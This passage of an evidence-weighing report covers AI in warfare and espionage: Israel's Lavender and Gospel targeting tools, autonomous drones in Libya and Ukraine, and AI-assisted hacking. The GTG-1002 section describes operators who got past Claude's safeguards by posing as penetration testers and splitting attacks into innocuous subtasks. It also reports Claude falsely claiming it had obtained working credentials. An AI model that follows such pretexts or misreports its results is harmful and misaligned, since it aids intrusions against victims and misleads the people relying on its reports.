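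Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until early 2023, said that the directorate had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza but produced 100 a day in the 11-day war of May 2021, which would be about 1,100 in total. However, an after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America attributed only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to the Gospel. Both figures could be right if Kochavi was counting the whole directorate's output, because its hundreds of employees also find targets without the Gospel.

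The same report identified a flaw in the Gospel's data. Analysts had thrown away their notes on places they had examined and rejected, so the program had examples of targets but none of places that only looked like targets. A program trained on such data may learn that weapons stores receive deliveries at night but not that bakeries do too.

### How Lavender rates people

Lavender concerns people. The main account of it is Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. It relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. According to them, the process worked roughly like this:

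1. Developers gave the program data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The program learned which characteristics they had in common. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.
3. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
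4. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. Other programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the person entered his family's home.

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90% were connected to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to use the results without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Approval to bomb still depended on an estimate of how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

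The 10% error rate is unreliable because it depends on the threshold for marking someone as a militant, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. Suppose that 35,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were militants. A list of 37,000 names with 3,700 errors would mean that Lavender had wrongly marked about one in 600 non-militants. If a lower threshold doubled that rate to one in 300, at least 17% of the names would be wrong, even if the list also included every militant. The sample's size adds less uncertainty. If staff checked 400 names and 90% were right, the true figure was probably between 87% and 93%.

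The result of the sample check also depends on how "militant" was defined. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

One officer gave the 20-second figure when describing his own work. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, gave AP a less extreme comparison under his own name. He said a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve one air strike, whereas the military now approved hundreds a week.

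### Where the IDF and the officers disagree

The IDF replied in a statement that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The Guardian published the statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). This table compares the officers' account with that statement and the IDF's longer explanation.

| Point | The six officers | The IDF | Do they agree? |
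|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Analysts used both tools in the war | Analysts use both tools | Yes |
| Subject | The Gospel marks buildings, Lavender marks people | The Gospel suggests objects, Lavender holds data on people | Largely |
| Final approval | A person gives it | A commander gives it | Yes, on the formal rule |
| Prediction | Lavender rates how likely someone is to be a militant | The IDF uses no AI that tries to predict this | No |
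| The list | Up to 37,000 potential targets | Not a list of operatives eligible for attack | No |
| Checking | Sometimes seconds, to confirm the target's sex | An independent examination by an analyst | No |
| Civilian deaths | A fixed limit for junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike | No |

Lavender's existence was not seriously disputed after that. An IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended its use within days (UPI, 2024). *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary in Opinio Juris, adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

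The officers have better evidence than the IDF on whether Israel uses software to predict who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He may have wanted to impress his audience, but he was speaking before the war and was not responding to an accusation. An intelligence officer also told AP that Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100, using information such as family ties and intercepted calls.

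The system in the lecture may not have been Lavender. The lecturer said the military first used the system in May 2021, whereas Abraham's sources said the army developed Lavender for the current war. The lecture still contradicts the IDF's statement that it has no such AI. Even if Lavender is a database, it could store ratings that another program has calculated.

It is harder to tell how far officers relied on the ratings. The IDF mostly answers by citing its rules, which require an analyst to examine each suggestion and a second officer to approve it. Abraham's sources described what they did in the first weeks of the war, when they may have ignored those rules or had permission to skip the checks. The IDF also denies that the tools select targets "autonomously", but this does not address the officers' main complaint that people approved the results with hardly any checking.

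Several of the officers admitted things that reflect badly on them. One said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes, and another said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. Not all of them were hostile to Lavender. B. said it had "proven itself" and that he trusted it more than he would trust a grieving soldier. But an officer who approved many deadly strikes has a reason to say that the machine made the decision, and those who agreed to talk to a critical magazine may not have been typical. Abraham himself called for a ceasefire in early 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. The IDF, which faces accusations of war crimes, has at least as strong a reason to deny careless checking.

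A later Washington Post report, summarised by The Jerusalem Post, offers some separate support by describing a debate among senior IDF officers over whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny. The Guardian's article on Lavender offers less independent support, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) notes. UPI then credited the figure of 37,000 to The Guardian, so a reader could mistake the +972, Guardian and UPI reports for three independent sources when they rely on the same six officers.

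RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. If the software recorded when officers opened and approved each file, the IDF could test the claim that checks took about 20 seconds by publishing a sample of those times. Some officers probably approved targets after very brief checks early in the war, but nobody outside the military knows how many did so or for how long.

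Both sides also claim to know how the software changed the outcome, but neither compares the war with what would have happened without it. Abraham writes that thousands of people died because of Lavender's decisions, while the IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage", according to NZ Herald. If the officers are right, people decided to bomb junior militants at home and set the number of civilians they could kill. Those decisions would have been deadly even if the army had compiled its list by hand, though it could hardly have listed 37,000 names that way in a few weeks.

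### Microsoft's records

The evidence about commercial AI is of another kind. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation, drew on internal company data. The reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. They found three measures of rising use:

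- In March 2024 the Israeli military used Microsoft and OpenAI's AI services nearly 200 times as much as before the week leading up to the October attack.
- The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.
- Its use of Microsoft's servers for computing rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

The first figure, a 200-fold increase, is the hardest to interpret because the published accounts don't give the starting level. If the military had been transcribing 10 hours of recordings a week, the increase would bring it to 2,000 hours, enough to occupy 50 full-time listeners. If it had started at 1,000 hours, it would have reached 200,000, enough for 5,000 listeners. The figure also combines different services. AP reports heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models, but the data did not show which OpenAI models were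 used.

The records are still strong evidence of access and use. They list at least 635 subscriptions under particular units, bases or code words, including "8200". About two weeks after the attack, someone at that unit's base asked Microsoft to postpone maintenance because an interruption could affect "life-saving systems".

In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli army's computing centre, told an audience of about 100 that the military was using commercial cloud and AI services. Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data* calls this the first public confirmation. Dembinsky credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, but it is unclear from published accounts of her talk which products she meant.

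An intelligence officer told AP that the Israeli military uses Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Analysts then search the text for suspicious passages, such as people giving each other directions, and compare what they find with the military's own targeting systems. The translations can therefore affect who becomes a target, even though the translation software does not select targets.

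Mistakes can spread the same way. The officer said that the Arabic word for the grip of a rocket launcher also means "payment", and that a mistranslation nearly put people discussing payments on target lists. In another case, the only supposedly incriminating item in several people's files was a spreadsheet called "finals", which listed at least 1,000 school pupils taking exams. The officer caught both errors, the first because he happened to be there.

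### What a supplier can see

In May 2025, nearly three months after the investigation, Microsoft publicly confirmed that it provided cloud and AI services to Israel's Defence Ministry. It said it had reviewed documents, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, and had found "no evidence to date" that its technology had been used "to target or harm people" in Gaza (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reproduces the statement).

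Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the IDF did on other companies' clouds. Even on Azure, an employee fixing a storage problem would not normally learn that a transcript had led to an air strike. The review would probably have found nothing even if the military had used Azure in targeting, so its result is weak evidence that the military did not.

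In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The next month Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the Defence Ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company was enforcing its terms of service, according to Value The Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. Smith also said Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's content. The September decision was about mass surveillance, so it doesn't contradict the May review of targeting and harm, but Microsoft made it after journalists had told the company what to look for.

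What a supplier can learn depends on where the software runs:

- **On its ordinary cloud**, the supplier can see the account, the type and amount of each service, the bill and any requests for help. It may be technically able to read the content, unless the customer has encrypted it with its own keys, but contracts usually restrict this.
- **On a "sovereign cloud"**, it may see much less. Emaan Haseem, a software engineer whom Google fired after a protest, told AP that she had helped test a system so separate that Google itself could not access or track the data. She later learned from news reports that Google was building one for Israel. Google did not answer questions about it.
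- **On the customer's own servers**, the supplier may know only what it sold and which updates it delivered, much as Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks its copies of Claude.

The unit may have kept the ability to do the work, since it could move its recordings to another company or its own machines. There is no public evidence that the Gospel or Lavender stopped working.

### Classifiers and language models

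As the officers describe it, Lavender is a classifier, a program that takes facts about a person and returns a category or a score. Banks have long used classifiers to spot stolen credit cards. Large language models instead generate text in response to text. The IDF was using the Gospel more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nothing in the public descriptions of either targeting tool suggests that it uses a frontier model.

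Some of the commercial software may have been at the frontier. GPT-4 was among the best models available in early 2024, and Azure customers could use it, but the records don't show that the military did. OpenAI also makes Whisper, which transcribes and translates speech and sometimes invents sentences. The evidence supports heavy wartime use of OpenAI's models, probably for intelligence work, but doesn't show that a frontier language model selected people to bomb.

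The IDF asked OpenAI to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems, without success, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The IDF then worked on its own language model, with help from reservists who had built such models in civilian jobs. This would give it possession of a model, not just access to one. A former intelligence official named Sayedoff recalled in a presentation that at first "we had no clue how to train a foundation model". The IDF declined to answer questions about the model, and the model's use in operations remains unconfirmed.

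Even careful reporting blurs these differences when it says only "AI". An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the past three years. The officer could have meant the Gospel, a translation program or both. In November 2023 an Israeli strike in Lebanon hit a car and killed three girls and their grandmother. The officer thought AI had probably picked out a house and people had later decided to attack the car. The military denied using AI during the strike but would not say whether AI had helped select the target.

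Statements from 2026 are no more specific. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's operational data unit, calls shared digital systems a "game changer" in the war with Iran but does not identify a model. The IDF updated its explanation of the Gospel and Lavender on 19 October 2026 and still describes both as aids for analysts. Haaretz obtained more detailed internal documents about Server in the Sky, software on board Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets in their camera footage. This task requires image recognition but not a language model. Haaretz reported that the IDF had used the software extensively over Gaza.

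## Autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine

Reporters learned about the image-recognition software on Israel's Hermes drones from internal documents. For the attack drones used in Libya and Ukraine, the public evidence is mostly wreckage, photographs and statements by manufacturers and armies. Soldiers can identify the parts of a crashed drone, but they can seldom tell from them whether a person or the software chose the target. News organisations nevertheless reported the first killing by an AI drone in 2021, and again in 2026.

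### Two sentences about the Kargu-2

In 2020 the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, supported by Turkey, was fighting forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the UN panel that monitored the arms embargo on the country, contains two sentences about the Kargu-2 drone that made news around the world. The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area, then dives onto a target and explodes.

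According to the first sentence, after the Tripoli government announced an offensive on 27 March 2020, convoys and retreating Haftar fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones *or* by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. According to the second, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

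The word "or" leaves unclear which weapon hit whom, since the Tripoli government also had larger Turkish drones with human pilots. "Without requiring" describes what the programming allowed, so the drones may still have had a connection and an operator choosing the targets. Neither sentence mentions a death, and the "significant casualties" in the next paragraph refers to losses of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

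The date is also less certain than most coverage suggested. Many articles placed the attack in March 2020, but the Panel wrote only that it came after the announcement of 27 March. Its table of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date the Panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya.

A footnote lists the sources for the whole account of the fighting, including confidential military sources, UN reporting, two think-tank publications and social media, but does not link any of them to the sentence about programming. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French military analysis, argues that nobody could establish full autonomy without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals. The Panel said it relied on corroborated evidence, and one of its confidential sources may have known how the drones were programmed, but readers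 cannot tell whether that person had seen the software or only sales material.

### How the story grew

*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Zachary Kallenborn and David Hambling with first reporting the passage. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* quotes Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, as writing that *if* an autonomous attack killed anyone, it would probably be the first known case of its kind.

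Other journalists often kept this "if" in the text but made a stronger claim in the headline or opening. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opens by saying that a drone able to choose its own targets attacked soldiers, and only then adds "if confirmed". Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds to its headline that this happened "with no human input". Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021) attributes the drone's use in combat to the UN. Even The Verge's otherwise sceptical article said that Haftar's forces had suffered the "significant casualties".

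STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously. According to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia, he said an operator presses a button and can cancel the attack until the last moment. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it, but TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as conceding that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field". In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), unnamed Turkish military sources confirmed that the drone had been in Libya several times. They said it flew by itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided what to strike.

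The denials are hard to reconcile with STM's advertising. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites the company's claim that the drone uses machine learning to "select and engage" targets. A manufacturer has a reason to advertise autonomy to buyers and to deny it once the UN connects its product to an embargo violation, so neither the advertising nor the denials are good evidence of what happened in Libya.

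Specialists corrected the story within weeks. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, pointed out that the UN experts did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case published by the Red Cross, reproduces the Verge article, in which two experts disagree. Kallenborn thought the UN text "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the same fighting involved rockets and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

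The claim that the Kargu-2 was first also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects, without an operator choosing the radar. If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, it preceded the Kargu-2 by decades. The new element in Libya may have been software that recognises vehicles or people in images.

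There is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was used in Libya, since the Turkish sources and the UN Panel agree on this. There is no public evidence that anyone used its autonomous mode. Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

### What an update can change

To see why the two look alike, it helps to follow what the software on such a drone does:

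1. The camera takes perhaps ten or more pictures a second.
2. A program called a detector marks the objects in each picture and gives each one a category, such as "lorry", and a score for how confident it is.
3. The software discards objects with low scores or in the wrong category.
4. Someone or something chooses one of the remaining objects.
5. A tracking program follows that object from picture to picture and steers the drone into it.

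In the most common system, usually called terminal guidance, a person does the fourth step. The pilot flies the drone close to a vehicle and marks it on a screen, and the drone completes the dive even if jamming cuts the radio link. In an autonomous system, the software does that step, for example by choosing the object with the highest score. Both systems can use the same camera, processor and detector.

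An engineer could therefore make a piloted drone choose its own targets without adding new parts, through an update that removes the instruction to wait for the pilot's choice. Another update could replace the list of target categories, so that a drone trained to find tanks also looks for petrol pumps. Some drones, such as the Kargu-2, need no update because the operator can select the mode before launch.

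### The V2U's parts

In June 2025 Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published details of the components in the V2U, a Russian attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for running AI programs on machines such as robots.

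The V2U has only one satellite-navigation module, which is easy to jam. The agency inferred that the drone probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* also qualifies this explanation with "presumably". If so, the V2U would use its processor and camera for navigation even if it never chose a target. It also has a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* reports that a pilot can fly it over the mobile network.

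Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (2025) combines the agency's parts list with posts by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash. In May 2025 he reported 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front. He also described seven V2Us circling above the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at cars and people in the market. He thought coloured wing markings helped the drones recognise one another.

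If the account is accurate, the circling suggests that software was coordinating the group, though seven pilots or a route planned in advance could produce a similar pattern. The circling is even weaker evidence of who chose the market as a target. Calibre Defence concluded that the drone's navigation was the most interesting part and that its targeting was hard to assess, because nobody outside Russia knew what the software had been trained to attack. It also noted that Western drone makers such as Helsing and Skydio use Jetson computers, so finding one in a wreck is poor evidence of autonomous targeting.

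### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded. The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. On 24 August, the New York Times reported that AI had been guiding the drone, citing Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the drone as a Molniya ("Lightning"), a cheap type that Russia mass-produces.

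According to the Ukrainian account, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that investigators found a camera and a minicomputer in the wreck from 6 July, but no antenna for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* adds that the American reporters saw two unexploded drones from earlier attacks. Both contained Jetson Orin modules, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the newspaper's photograph was its product.

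The data on the module that the Ukrainians analysed was not encrypted, so they could read pictures of terrain and the program's code. They concluded that the program's makers had trained it to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the data came from drones that had not exploded. The headline of Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) continues "The code that told it what to look for was readable", which suggests that the code came from the drone that killed the three people, but it apparently came from others like it.

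This matters because drones from one factory can carry different software, whereas the sarin at Khan Shaykhun carried chemical traces of how it was made. The missing antenna helps show how the drone was controlled, since it makes a radio pilot very unlikely. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* reports that Ukrainian commanders first inferred autonomy from the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules. However, Rzeczpospolita points out that a drone without an antenna might just be following a programmed route. Someone could have entered the petrol station's coordinates and let the drone fly into it.

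The terrain pictures could help decide between these explanations. Tu.no describes them as pictures and maps that the drone made on its way, which would make them a partial record of what the camera and computer did in flight. Rzeczpospolita mentions only stored pictures of terrain, which Russian technicians could have loaded before take-off for navigation.

Autonomous targeting is still the best explanation. Engineers have little reason to train a program to find propane tanks and install it in drones heading for petrol stations unless they want the drones to aim at the tanks. But the reporters and Nvidia confirmed only the hardware. Ukrainian specialists interpreted the code, and their country benefits when the world sees Russian weapons as alarming and full of American parts. An outside laboratory could check their interpretation by running the program on pictures of petrol stations and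 seeing what it marks.

The press again broadened the claim. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that, if confirmed, this would be the first documented case of *civilians* dying in an attack by a *Russian* drone with such a system. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) calls it the first time that AI-operated equipment had killed anyone. An opinion article in The Moscow Times is titled *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026). By the Ukrainians' own account, the software was looking for propane tanks and missed them, so it did not select the three people who died.

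### From parts to behaviour

The table compares the published evidence for the three drones.

| Finding | What it supports | Kargu-2 in Libya | V2U | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and processor | The software could run | Maker's description | Ukrainian parts list | Ukrainian findings and press photographs |
| Recognition code | Someone installed the function | None reported | None reported | Ukrainian reading of similar drones |
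| No antenna | No pilot steered it by radio | Not reported | It has a modem | Reported for the wreck |
| Flight log or radio record | The function was active | None reported | None reported | Possibly pictures from the flight |
| Behaviour in an attack | Software was steering or choosing | No detailed description | Group attacks | Flight towards a petrol station |

A log is the best of these because it may record which objects the detector marked, which one the software chose and whether a command arrived from outside. Radio records are less direct because a receiver near the target would also pick up no signal if a pilot were steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable. For the V2U, the Ukrainian mobile company could in principle check whether the SIM card was sending video when the drone dived.

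A drone's behaviour under jamming can show that software is steering it, but not always that software chose the target. If a drone follows a moving lorry around a bend after jamming cuts its link, software must be steering it, because stored coordinates would take it to where the lorry used to be. The pilot may still have marked the lorry before losing the link. If the lorry came out of a barn only after the link failed, the pilot could not have marked it, and the drone almost certainly chose it. An observer would need to know to the second when the link failed and when the lorry came out.

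### Newer Russian drones and their errors

Ukrainian officials have since reported similar software in larger weapons. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, described machine vision in the jet-powered Geran-4. His own assessment was that Russia was also using AI to plan its raids, though he said the extent of its AI use was hard to judge. An earlier Ukrainian claim was about a Shahed drone called the MS001, which also had a Jetson Orin. Nvidia replied, in Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, that it sells the modules to students, developers and startups, but not in Russia.

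In December 2026 Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he also said that automatic target recognition still makes many errors.

A drone that examines ten pictures a second for ten minutes examines 6,000 pictures. If its detector wrongly identifies a target in 0.1% of them, it will raise six false alarms in one flight. Engineers can remove random errors by requiring the same object to appear in several pictures in a row, but this helps much less when an object such as a garden shed looks like a fuel tank from every angle.

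### What Ukraine claims for its own drones

Ukrainian drone makers and military units have also claimed successes. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that, with autonomous navigation, one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. If each drone has the same independent chance of success, a drop from 8.5 drones on average to 1.5 would mean the success rate rose from about 12% to about 67%. Confirming this would require records of flights with and without the software, against similar targets and under similar jamming. The figure also concerns only reaching the target, which a person may still have chosen.

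The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact with their operators, but still relied on people to tell targets apart. By May 2026, experts were making stronger claims about Ukraine's Hornet drone. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI would then direct them onto Russian military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

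Brown, an informed outsider, described the system, but the article does not mention that he had examined one. The Hornets come down in Russian-controlled territory, so Russian investigators are in the best position to open them, but they would have reasons to exaggerate or conceal what they found.

In September 2026 RT, a Russian state outlet, reported that Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, had said Russia was ahead in drones with neural networks. He said Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale. RT had an obvious reason to publicise the remark, but Beskrestnov had little reason to exaggerate Russia's abilities, except perhaps to push his own government to act faster. Both his statement and Brown's could be true if Ukraine was using Hornets against vehicles but lacked software to find individual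 soldiers.

### Small models and large claims

None of these drones needs a frontier model. A detector sorts shapes into a few categories, and common open-source detectors have between about 3 million and 70 million weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest of these takes up about 140 megabytes. A language model with a trillion weights takes up about 14,000 times as much and would not fit on a module that costs a few hundred dollars. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers save time and money by adapting open-source vision models. Published accounts do not identify the model in the Molniya, but Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it as a tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

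A country's position in the race to build large models is therefore a poor guide to whether it can field such a drone. The two tasks have little in common, though Dubow treats it as surprising that Russia managed this while struggling in AI. Frontier developers need tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a drone maker needs a cheap module, a few good engineers and many pictures of its targets. The pictures may be the hardest to get, but the war supplies them. Brown said that Ukraine had trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

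## State-linked hacking with AI

AI use is usually harder to establish in hacking than in drones, where Ukrainian investigators could open a crashed drone and find the processor that ran its software. A hacked organisation usually has only logs of the intruder's commands, and can seldom tell from them whether a person or a program wrote the commands. The best evidence of AI use has come from companies that supplied the model and from servers that the intruders left exposed. Investigators may know which model a group used without knowing who the group was, or the reverse.

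### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. Each time PromptLock ran, it prompted gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write new code for searching, copying and encrypting files. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It said that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work and that it had not seen the program used in an attack.

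About a week later, ESET added that PromptLock was a prototype by engineers at New York University, who had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype. ESET had described the code correctly, but could not tell from the samples whether criminals or academics had made them. The engineers had built a model into a working system, but nobody had used it in an operation.

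### What Anthropic saw of GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic described a real operation but provided no code for outsiders to examine. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, it reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts as it found them. It had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

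The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing a client's defences. Their framework divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to several copies of Claude. The copies examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried passwords and sorted the stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and approved perhaps four to six important steps in each campaign.

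Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, but this figure depends on how one counts. If people took six of the 40 steps in a hypothetical intrusion, the AI's share would be 85%, even if those six included choosing the victim and deciding what to steal. Counting hours of labour could give a much lower share, because people had to build the framework first. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site CyberScoop that building it took the most human work.

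Anthropic could log the group's requests, Claude's answers and the results that the group's tools returned to Claude. Such logs are direct evidence of Claude's involvement and speed. But Anthropic acknowledged that it can only see the use of Claude, so its logs would not include anything the operators did by hand or with another model, or show who finally received the data. The logs also contain false reports from Claude, which sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so its reports alone could not establish that a break-in had succeeded.

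Anthropic did not publish victims' names, full prompts or detailed reasons for blaming China. It also left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained about the missing indicators. The news site BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information. Dan Tentler, an American security specialist, told Ars Technica he did not believe that attackers got so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic was frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

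Anthropic replied to only some of this. It corrected its claim that the group had made thousands of requests per second, saying instead that the group had made thousands in total, often several per second. Klein told the Wall Street Journal that as many as four intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic justified developing models that can be misused like this by saying that defenders need the same abilities and that its own staff had used Claude to analyse the evidence.

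Tentler's objection has weakened. Models completed long simulated attacks in British government tests in 2026, and several security companies have seen agents used in real intrusions. Beaumont's complaint remains valid, because nobody outside Anthropic and its confidential partners can check the attribution. Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe its model as powerful, although reporting that spies had used it undetected for a time was also embarrassing. Claude's part in the operation is well supported, the number of victims is less so, and the link to the Chinese state rests almost entirely on Anthropic's judgment.

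### ARTEX and its copies

GTG-1002 depended on Claude, and Anthropic could end its access. ARTEX, an agent framework that appeared the following summer, lets its users change models. It was made for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays specialists to break into its systems and report the flaws. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of how it works. The operator sets the targets, one agent plans the next step, others carry it out and record what they learn, and a final agent writes a report. ARTEX has no model of its own and can switch to another supplier if an account with one runs out.

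The main official account is the FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), which says attackers have run ARTEX with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, are the most common on the attackers' servers that researchers have analysed. ARTEX's agents are language models connected to existing hacking tools, though the FBI calls them "super intelligence". Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. The framework is also noisy, because by default it does not hide its bursts of requests.

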